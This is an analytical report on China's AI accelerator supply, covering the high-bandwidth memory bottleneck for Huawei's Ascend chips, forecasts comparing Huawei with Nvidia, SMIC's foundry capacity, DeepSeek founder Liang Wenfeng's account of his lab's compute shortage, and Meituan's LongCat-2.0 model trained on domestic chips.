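An AI accelerator combines logic and memory dies made on separate wafers, and some parts are ruined at each step of production. A foundry makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Huawei increasingly uses SMIC for this step. A memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then thins them, stacks eight or more and wires them together to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring.

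The scarcest part limits how many AI chips China can make, because a logic die is unusable without memory. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects the same figure. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each chip's peak speed.

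| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to slightly less than the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI reports, presumably because of rounding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100e. Nvidia's average chip is therefore worth 3.9 H100e and Huawei's 0.59, and a fourfold gap in units becomes a far larger gap in compute:

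$$\frac{5.9\text{ million}}{1.5\text{ million}}\times\frac{3.9}{0.59}\approx 3.9\times 6.6\approx 26$$

Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, which Epoch AI rounds to a 25-fold gap. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6 percent.

Nvidia's side of the comparison depends on how soon it ships Rubin. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e and a Rubin about 8.6, so an average of 3.9 per chip implies that roughly a fifth of Nvidia's chips this year are Rubins. If all the Rubins were delayed until 2027 and Nvidia sold B300s instead, the gap would be 17 times.

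Huawei doesn't publish its output, and estimates differ widely even for 2025. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeats an official estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The estimates may differ partly because they don't count the same chips as Chinese production. The committee says that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that diverted them to Huawei. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the 910C. Chips made with these foreign parts are just as useful to a lab, but counting them doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make once the parts run out.

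### Why memory is the bottleneck

In the last months of 2024, before the December controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it, with 16 gigabytes in each. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, which gives 166.4 million gigabytes. By its estimate, Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 used 121.6 million, including a 20 percent loss in packaging. Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so with the same loss the remainder is enough for

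$$\frac{166.4-121.6}{128}\times 0.8 = 0.28\text{ million chips}$$

Memory smuggled into China in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to the 430,000 in the table. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpiled memory couldn't have been used in the 950DT, which has only four places for HBM and needs larger, faster stacks.

After that, Huawei's supply of HBM depends on smugglers and two Chinese companies: CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects a monthly rate of 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. In its estimate, the accelerators finished in 2026 therefore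 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, well before it was due to reach 30,000 a month. Without these two assumptions, the estimate for 2026 would be four times as high.

Each memory wafer also supplies only a few chips. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. Without the fourfold cut, about 306,000 memory wafers would supply 960,000 chips, or about three per wafer. This assumes a 950DT with 96 gigabytes, a smaller version that Epoch AI thinks better suits what CXMT can make. A logic wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. On these rough numbers, Huawei needs about eight wafers of memory for every wafer of logic.

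Poor yields explain much of this. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, meets specifications, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, and one of Reuters' sources expected its memory to cost more than foreign HBM. A company that could get enough memory elsewhere would be unlikely to buy it on those terms.

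The report also casts doubt on the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts possible mass production in 2027, and the House committee wrote in 2026 that China still had virtually no domestic supply. The estimate could still be right if CXMT was already delivering older HBM3 in large quantities. Without the 240,000 chips, Huawei's 2026 total would fall by only 14 percent, to about 760,000 H100e, because the 950PR and the stockpile account for most of it. The same delay would reduce the total more in 2027, because the stockpile would be gone.

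Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI treated unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply smugglers as sales of smuggled HBM, then calculated the amount of memory sold by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Reuters' sources say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean they sold a third as much memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM would fall to about 27,000.

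Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. More spending by customers therefore doesn't produce many more chips, at least not quickly, and mostly determines who gets them. Export controls don't explain the whole price increase, because memory is scarce worldwide.

### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of performance

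Epoch AI's forecast up to 2028 counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. For 2026 that leaves the 240,000 950DTs, and Nvidia's lead in compute is nearly 200 times rather than 25. Epoch AI splits the lead into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
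| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The total compute and total bandwidth rows each equal the memory row multiplied by the matching per-gigabyte row. By 2028, CXMT should have many more wafers and better yields, so the memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its earlier size. But Nvidia will have moved mainly to Rubin Ultra, which does far more computation per gigabyte of memory, and this cancels most of Huawei's gain. Huawei's output rises to around 1 million H100e, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million.

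The estimate that Nvidia leads by 200 times makes Chinese industry look weaker than it is, because it leaves out Huawei's 950PR. Huawei can probably get that chip's memory in China too, and adding the 750,000 950PRs would quadruple the 2026 total to 500,000 H100 equivalents and reduce Nvidia's lead to 46 times. Labs can't use the 950PR for everything, but that isn't a reason to exclude it, since the 950DT is also limited.

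The ninefold lead in compute per gigabyte is also uncertain, because it assumes that Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports gave the chip about a terabyte, and more recent ones say that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because it is short of HBM too. With a terabyte per chip, Nvidia's memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and its lead in total compute would be closer to 25 times than 100, so Nvidia has strong reasons to use less. Huawei could also use less memory per unit of compute, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity to make them could become the limit.

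More memory alone wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provide, which would cost over $40 billion. Huawei's output would then reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. In another rough calculation, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

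### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

McGuire forecast in late 2025 that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This was his aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes twice as many chips as in his median case.

| | McGuire, median | McGuire, aggressive | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
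| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei chips, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | – |
| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 | under 3% | 4% | under 4% |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, 2027 | 1% | 2% | about 1% (Chinese HBM only) |

McGuire's aggressive estimate for 2025 is now Epoch AI's central estimate. For 2026, both forecasts put Huawei's output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's, but this is partly a coincidence, because McGuire's figures for both companies are higher by about the same factor. His aggressive scenario has Huawei making a million 910Cs and a million 950s, together worth 1.27 million H100e, which is 44 percent more than Epoch AI's total. For that to be 4 percent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would have to make about 32 million H100e, while Epoch AI expects 23 million.

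The larger difference is in method. McGuire started from published estimates of Huawei's output and assumed it would grow, while Epoch AI calculated how many chips the memory supply would allow. His forecast of 4 million chips in 2027 would equal 2 million H100e, twice what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support in 2028. Huawei's share still falls to 2 percent, because he expects Nvidia's output to grow to about 100 million H100e in 2027, a level Epoch AI doesn't expect until 2028.

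The estimate of a low single-digit share for 2026 seems fairly reliable because quite different assumptions lead to it. How far the share falls afterwards depends on when Nvidia ships its new chips and how quickly CXMT's yields improve, and both are uncertain.

### The other Chinese suppliers

Huawei makes less than half of China's AI chips. In October 2026, China Money Network put the year's output from all Chinese suppliers at 3.5 million chips, more than double the previous year's. That total included about a million chips that foreign foundries make for these suppliers. Demand was above 5 million. If Huawei accounts for 1.5 million, the other suppliers, including Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Hygon, make about 2 million.

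How much compute these chips add depends on their type. McGuire rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80 percent of Nvidia's A100, or about 0.25 H100e. China's total would be about 1.4 million H100e if all 2 million chips matched the Siyuan 590, and 1.9 million if they all matched the Ascend 950. Those totals are 6 to 8 percent of Nvidia's output. A comparison between countries should also include Google, whose chips McGuire expected to add about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025. If the same holds for 2026, China makes about 5 or 6 percent as much as the two American companies combined. Even that could be too high, because the unit count may include small chips of little use for large models.

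These suppliers are doing very well inside China. Li (2026) reports in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* that Cambricon's revenue rose by 108 percent in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), with a gross margin near 55 percent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate the market for AI servers. By July, Chinese suppliers held more than half of the domestic AI chip market, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to rise much higher.

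Market share is a poor guide to whether labs have enough chips. Nvidia's share falls when the US or Chinese government blocks its sales, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. With supply at 3.5 million and demand above 5 million, Chinese chipmakers could have the whole market and still leave 30 percent of demand unmet. Some buyers have filled the gap with over a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*.

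### SMIC's capacity

All these designers need logic dies as well as memory, and many of them want the same production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7-nanometre-class capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), attributes 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 to Huawei and 11 percent to Cambricon. That leaves 46 percent for the other 13 AI chip companies and any other customers.

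This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei. Half of Huawei's chips this year use no HBM, so something else must limit their number. It could be SMIC's capacity, or demand for a chip that is good mainly at processing prompts. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts based on Chinese HBM are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short before memory does.

SMIC had little spare capacity in the second quarter, when it ran at 93.7 percent and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, and it shifted capacity towards Chinese customers, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC expects the supply chain for AI chips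 to stay tight through 2027 (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). But the capacity and revenue figures cover all of SMIC's lines, including those for much older chips, so they don't show how many advanced wafers it makes.

Capacity will probably grow, because Chinese chipmakers have bought a lot of equipment. The House committee reports that they spent $38 billion on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers in 2024. China accounted for 70 percent of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines that year, up from 26 percent in 2022. SMIC uses these machines, which are an older type. A second Chinese foundry, Huali, is reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai.

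In the short run, though, the US rule of November 2026 is likely to send SMIC more orders than it can fill, because the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. Until then, a foundry or packaging company could accept a Chinese design at 16 nanometres or below if it confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Now the designer needs a licence, or an official ruling that the chip isn't a controlled product, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business paper Economic Observer (经济观察报). The article also reports a market rumour, which TSMC had not confirmed, that TSMC has suspended the affected orders. Shares in the designer Enflame fell 20 percent on the day the rule took effect.

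The rule could cut off some or all of the million chips that China Money Network counted as made abroad. If Chinese designers lost all of them and SMIC couldn't make replacements, annual supply at the 2026 rate would fall to 2.5 million chips, half of what Chinese buyers want.

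## DeepSeek: a founder's account of what holds his lab back

DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's although DeepSeek had far less computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that a lack of compute explains nearly all of DeepSeek's lag behind American labs, and that Chinese researchers are about as good as American ones. He knows the lab better than any outsider, but he was raising money to buy chips when he said this. DeepSeek's technical reports and its attempts to use Huawei's chips provide some ways to check his account.

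### The failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips

After R1 came out, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Three people told the Financial Times in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascends but kept running into technical problems (summarized in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but the team still never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

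These problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May, according to SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, a forum summary of the same article. It lists unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software. All three accounts rely on one newspaper report with mostly anonymous sources, so they don't confirm each other. One source, the Berkeley AI researcher Ritwik Gupta, told the newspaper on the record that people consider Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

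The failure suggests that good engineers can't easily make up for bad chips. DeepSeek's staff had already trained a leading model on the slowed-down H800, and Huawei's engineers know the Ascend better than anyone. But software also takes engineering, and the failure was partly due to a shortage of it at Huawei rather than at DeepSeek. Nvidia has spent almost two decades on CUDA, the platform programmers use to run code on its chips, and Huawei started much later.

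### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training was done on them. Huawei didn't specify which stage, and there is no conclusive public evidence of which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

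Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. Huawei began shipping the Ascend 950 only in early 2026, and DeepSeek must have finished pre-training well before April to leave time for post-training. Huawei's older 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses for training.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also shows that the lab wrote training code specifically for Nvidia's chips. To make training runs exactly repeatable, its engineers rewrote parts of the backward pass, in which the chips work out how each parameter should change. This step is needed for training but not for answering users. The engineers gave every "SM" its own memory buffer, and SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processing units in its chips. DeepSeek tested one scheme, for moving data between experts, on both Nvidia's chips and Ascends, but the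 gains it reports are for inference and for generating answers during reinforcement learning. This doesn't rule out pre-training on Ascends, because DeepSeek could have written a second version of the code.

The run was also small enough for DeepSeek to do on Nvidia's chips. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the number of operations was

$$6 \times 49\text{ billion} \times 33\text{ trillion} \approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

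V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800 hours, for $5 million to $6 million. Training V4-Pro required about three times as many operations, which at the same speed would have taken 8.2 million H800 hours, or about five weeks on 10,000 chips.

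There is better evidence for using Ascends in post-training. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters, whereas many developers adjust only a few to save memory. A later paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), covers the same kind of post-training for the whole V4 family. Neither is close to a test of pre-training, since 1,000 910Cs at 30 percent utilization would need about 16 months to pre-train V4-Pro, even without interruptions.

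### How DeepSeek saves compute

V4's design shows how far good researchers can make up for a lack of chips. To write each new token, a model reads stored data about all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of memory and arithmetic in a long conversation. V4 merges the stored data of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Some of its layers then read only the most relevant entries, while others merge the data much more heavily and read all of it. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for stored data. The same chips could therefore serve almost four times as many very long conversations if arithmetic is the limit, and up to ten times as many if this memory is.

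DeepSeek also reduced V4's dependence on fast links. In a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the right experts and back. V4's code splits the experts into small groups, so that a chip can compute with one group while the data for the next is on its way. The chip never has to wait for data if

$$\frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{bytes per second over the links}} \le 6{,}144$$

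By this formula, an Ascend 950 running at its 8-bit peak needs links of about 0.16 terabytes per second, and Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second in each direction. A B300 needs about 0.8 terabytes per second, which its links reach within a rack of 72 chips but not between racks. V4 therefore suits Huawei's systems, which have weak chips and comparatively good links.

Clever design has not made size unimportant, though. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months in reasoning. V4-Flash can roughly match V4-Pro's reasoning when given more time to think, but it knows less, which DeepSeek attributes to its having fewer parameters. The extra thinking also takes more compute when the model is in use.

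### What Liang told investors

On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke for almost four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) published it with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI had tidied it, so names and numbers might be wrong. Huxiu had not heard the recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text.

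The transcript is still probably genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content, according to 李 and 温 (2026) in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Before the leak, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) had described a four-hour investor meeting in June. Fan and Li (2026) report in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because reports of the remarks had frustrated Liang, although Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

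Some details in the transcript are clearly unreliable. It mentions a "V3.2 Flash", but Flash is the name of a V4 model. It also quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek trained "V3" on Nvidia chips using TileLang, a programming language that DeepSeek is now adapting to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek used TileLang for V4, so he may have meant V4. If so, he was saying that V4 was pre-trained on Nvidia chips, but the transcript is too unreliable to establish that.

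These are his main figures, most of which also appear in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations by a Chinese news site:

| Subject | Liang's figure |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's compute | about 20,000 H100-equivalents, most of them only one or two months old |
| Huawei's allotment to DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascend 950s, worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Active parameters of the world's largest model | about 800 billion |
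| Active parameters of the largest Chinese models | tens of billions |
| Chips needed to train a model with 800 billion | 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s |
| DeepSeek's compute relative to American labs | one twentieth |
| DeepSeek's lag | 12 to 18 months, but also "6 to 12 months" and "two years" |

The first figure is surprisingly low. The chip analyst Dylan Patel had earlier guessed that DeepSeek, with access to High-Flyer's clusters, had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. High-Flyer may have kept many of them for itself, or Patel may have guessed too high. Liang also had a reason to choose a low count, since it made DeepSeek's achievements and its need for money look greater.

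His estimate for the largest model is plausible if the model has 800 billion active parameters, which is hard to check because American labs rarely publish such numbers. Training it on as many tokens as V4-Pro was trained on would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At 15 to 35 percent utilization, 50,000 GB300s could do that in three to seven weeks. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents would take about nine months at the speed of the V3 run, and the lab could not use them for anything else during that time. Liang likewise said that DeepSeek could force such a run through but could not do enough research beforehand.

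### Chips or money?

Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from the funding round. That sounds like a shortage of money. But it depends on what the chips cost, and Chinese buyers pay far more than American ones. The table shows the cost of 50,000 B300s, which fill 6,250 servers and stand in here for GB300s:

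| Price of an eight-chip server | Cost of 6,250 servers | Share of the 50 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| United States: $550,000 | 23 billion yuan | 46% |
| Chinese black market, April 2026: 7 million yuan | 44 billion yuan | 88% |
| Chinese black market, early November 2026: $2.8 million | 118 billion yuan | 236% |

DeepSeek could have bought the servers with less than half of its new money at the American price. At the Chinese price just before the meeting, the servers would have used nearly all of it, leaving little for networks, buildings and electricity. No smuggler could have delivered that many servers either. Liang's remark was therefore about right, but largely because export controls had raised the price.

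Another of his remarks points more clearly to chips as the constraint, because it implies that in the short run DeepSeek had more money than it could spend on them. He said that he would buy as many as he could get at a reasonable price, even at some premium, and would be delighted to spend the whole 50 billion yuan within six months. But he didn't expect to manage that, and said that spending even 20 billion in 2026 would be a superb result for his purchasing department.

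Money would soon become a limit if the controls disappeared. OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 is almost seven times DeepSeek's entire funding round. Liang attributed the gap both to Chinese labs being unable to buy enough chips and to their having less capital.

DeepSeek's shortage also seems to be mainly in research and training. According to 李 and 温's excerpts, Liang said that demand, not compute, will ultimately limit what DeepSeek can earn from business customers, and that cutting prices further would attract few new users. This fits Cunningham's estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day and that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran V4-Flash. His demand estimate leaves out DeepSeek's free chatbot, but DeepSeek still appears to be in a different position from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose technical lead complained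 in January that customers used most of its compute.

### Does the talent gap come from the compute gap?

Liang's boldest claim is that all the differences between Chinese and American labs, including the difference in talent, come from compute. This is the main point of Zhang's report on the meeting, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang argues that Chinese and American labs draw on much the same people, because a little over half of the best Chinese researchers go abroad and who leaves is more or less random. Those who stay have fewer chips, so they run fewer experiments and learn less.

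This could well be true of skills that people can only learn on the job, such as training a model on 50,000 chips. If so, comparing ten percent more chips with ten percent more staff understates the value of chips, because the extra chips would also make the existing staff better over the following years. But Liang offered no evidence that researchers at Chinese labs learn more slowly, and some of his other answers don't fit the claim.

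In the translation by Momentum Works (2026), a consultancy, Liang said that DeepSeek trails in post-training mainly because it has too little high-quality data labelled by people. He said that American labs started earlier and that neither more money nor more chips would let DeepSeek catch up faster. Earlier in the meeting, however, he had blamed the high cost of labelling, so money may matter too. He added that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. A lab that has to use its core researchers for this would probably benefit from having more skilled people.

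Liang also thinks the next generation of models will need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Nobody has found a method that works well. He compared the search for one to a lucky dip, and said it takes very few chips and mostly needs many people thinking about the problem. If he is right, DeepSeek's chances of making the breakthrough he most wants depend more on its researchers than on its compute.

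The size of the lag also suggests that talent makes a difference of its own. OpenAI's compute budget is roughly tripling in 2026. If the leaders' compute triples every year, a lab with a twentieth as much is where they were

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 3} \approx 2.7\text{ years}$$

earlier. Liang put DeepSeek's lag at 12 to 18 months, and its technical report puts V4's lag in reasoning at only three to six. Some of the difference comes from being a follower, and some from more efficient models, which are the work of DeepSeek's researchers. The calculation is rough, because a dollar buys more compute each year, so the true lag in compute is probably shorter than 2.7 years.

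Liang was equally relaxed about the wider shortage of AI specialists. He said it was temporary and already easing because companies can train people within two or three years, and he compared it to China's past shortage of pilots. The investor had asked mainly about other companies, which need people who can run DeepSeek's models and build on them. Liang extended his answer to the labs that develop models, but training many competent engineers is easier than training the few people who can invent something like V4's memory savings.

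Liang treated his own staff as hard to replace. He called keeping the team together DeepSeek's greatest interest, perhaps its only one, and the one thing on which he could not compromise. As long as nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would succeed sooner or later, and money and resources were no problem. Liu reports that the strictest condition for investors was a promise not to poach DeepSeek's staff. Liang said the funding round also helped retain employees by making their stock options valuable.

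This can be true even if compute is, as Liang claims, the greatest bottleneck. Losing the core team would hurt DeepSeek more than losing some of its chips, but adding a hundred researchers might help less than adding 10,000 chips, because the team already has more ideas than it can test at scale. In Liang's account, chips limit the training of large models, while people and time limit work on data and new ideas.

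Liang was unlikely to tell investors that his researchers were second-rate. But he also told them that all their money would not pay for the largest training run, which could have discouraged them from investing.

### Four Ascends for one GB300

Liang said that four Ascend 950s can replace one GB300 in any task, and that the only other drawback is a two-year delay. Cunningham's modelling supports him on inference. In raw computing power, Cunningham estimates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s to match one Blackwell chip, so DeepSeek's 16,000 are equivalent to between 3,100 and 3,600, slightly fewer than the 4,000 Liang claimed.

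Liang's ratio of four Ascends per GB300 is too favourable to Huawei for training. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten, replacing 50,000 GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, not the 200,000 Liang estimated. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Even Liang's estimate is well over half of that output, and DeepSeek's allotment of 16,000 is about a twentieth of it. Liang said large internet companies were getting more than 100,000 each.

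He was more accurate in saying that the allotment was enough to train a model of the current generation but not the next. Under Cunningham's assumptions about clusters, the chips would deliver 12 to 23 percent of their peak performance. At that rate, 16,000 of them could pre-train V4-Pro in one to two months, while the 800-billion-parameter model would take about 16 times as long.

Ascends also have a shorter useful life. Liang would write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, because after that they use too much electricity for the work they do. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, four Ascends cost about $27,000 a year over three years. A B300 at the black-market price of April 2026 cost $25,000 a year over five. For inference, a Chinese lab therefore paid about the same either way, and nearly twice the $14,000 a year that a B300 cost an American lab.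 This comparison slightly understates Huawei's relative cost, because the Nvidia prices include the rest of the server and the Ascend price does not.

### A second attempt at training on Huawei's chips

Liang predicted in May that within a year everyone would see that software was no longer a problem for Chinese chips and that only the production shortage remained. He said DeepSeek was buying the 950s mainly to help Huawei get the software right. He may already have been proved correct about inference. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for serving models on Ascends. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses this code to run V4.1 Flash. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that DeepSeek said its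 daily operations had shown that Ascends could handle inference at the highest standard.

Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is still unproven. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's claim, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek would use them for its next generation of models. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the 950 as the main hardware planned for that training. Hess (2026) writes in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.

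DeepSeek would have far more Ascends for this than it had in May. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports plans for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, ten times the earlier allotment and half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Under the same assumptions about utilization and breakdowns, that many chips could train the 800-billion-parameter model on V4-Pro's data in seven weeks to three months. If V5 succeeds where R2 failed, the obstacle in 2025 was probably immature software and hardware that engineers could improve. DeepSeek would then depend mostly on how many chips Huawei can deliver.

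## Meituan's LongCat-2.0: a large model trained on Chinese chips

On 30 June 2026, Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan almost certainly trained it on Huawei chips, finishing about a year after DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei chips in 2025. LongCat-2.0's training run is the strongest evidence from any run that a Chinese lab can train a very large model without Nvidia chips.

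### What Meituan disclosed

The main source is *LongCat-2.0*, the model card Meituan published with the model. LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Meituan reports training it on more than 35 trillion tokens "with no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and if it jumps and stays high, engineers have to roll back to an earlier saved copy. Meituan also writes that it ran the full training and the deployment "entirely on AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of closely connected machines.

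The card doesn't give the number of chips. Meituan's launch post, quoted in Nugraha's *LongCat 2.0* (2026), gives it as "over 50K AI ASICs". Nugraha points out that Meituan never calls the chips Chinese in the post and refers only to "alternative hardware platforms". Meituan was more direct in a statement quoted in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, where it said it could train large models "on domestic computing clusters". It has never named the chipmaker or published a technical paper. Cunningham finds its account feasible and consistent, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

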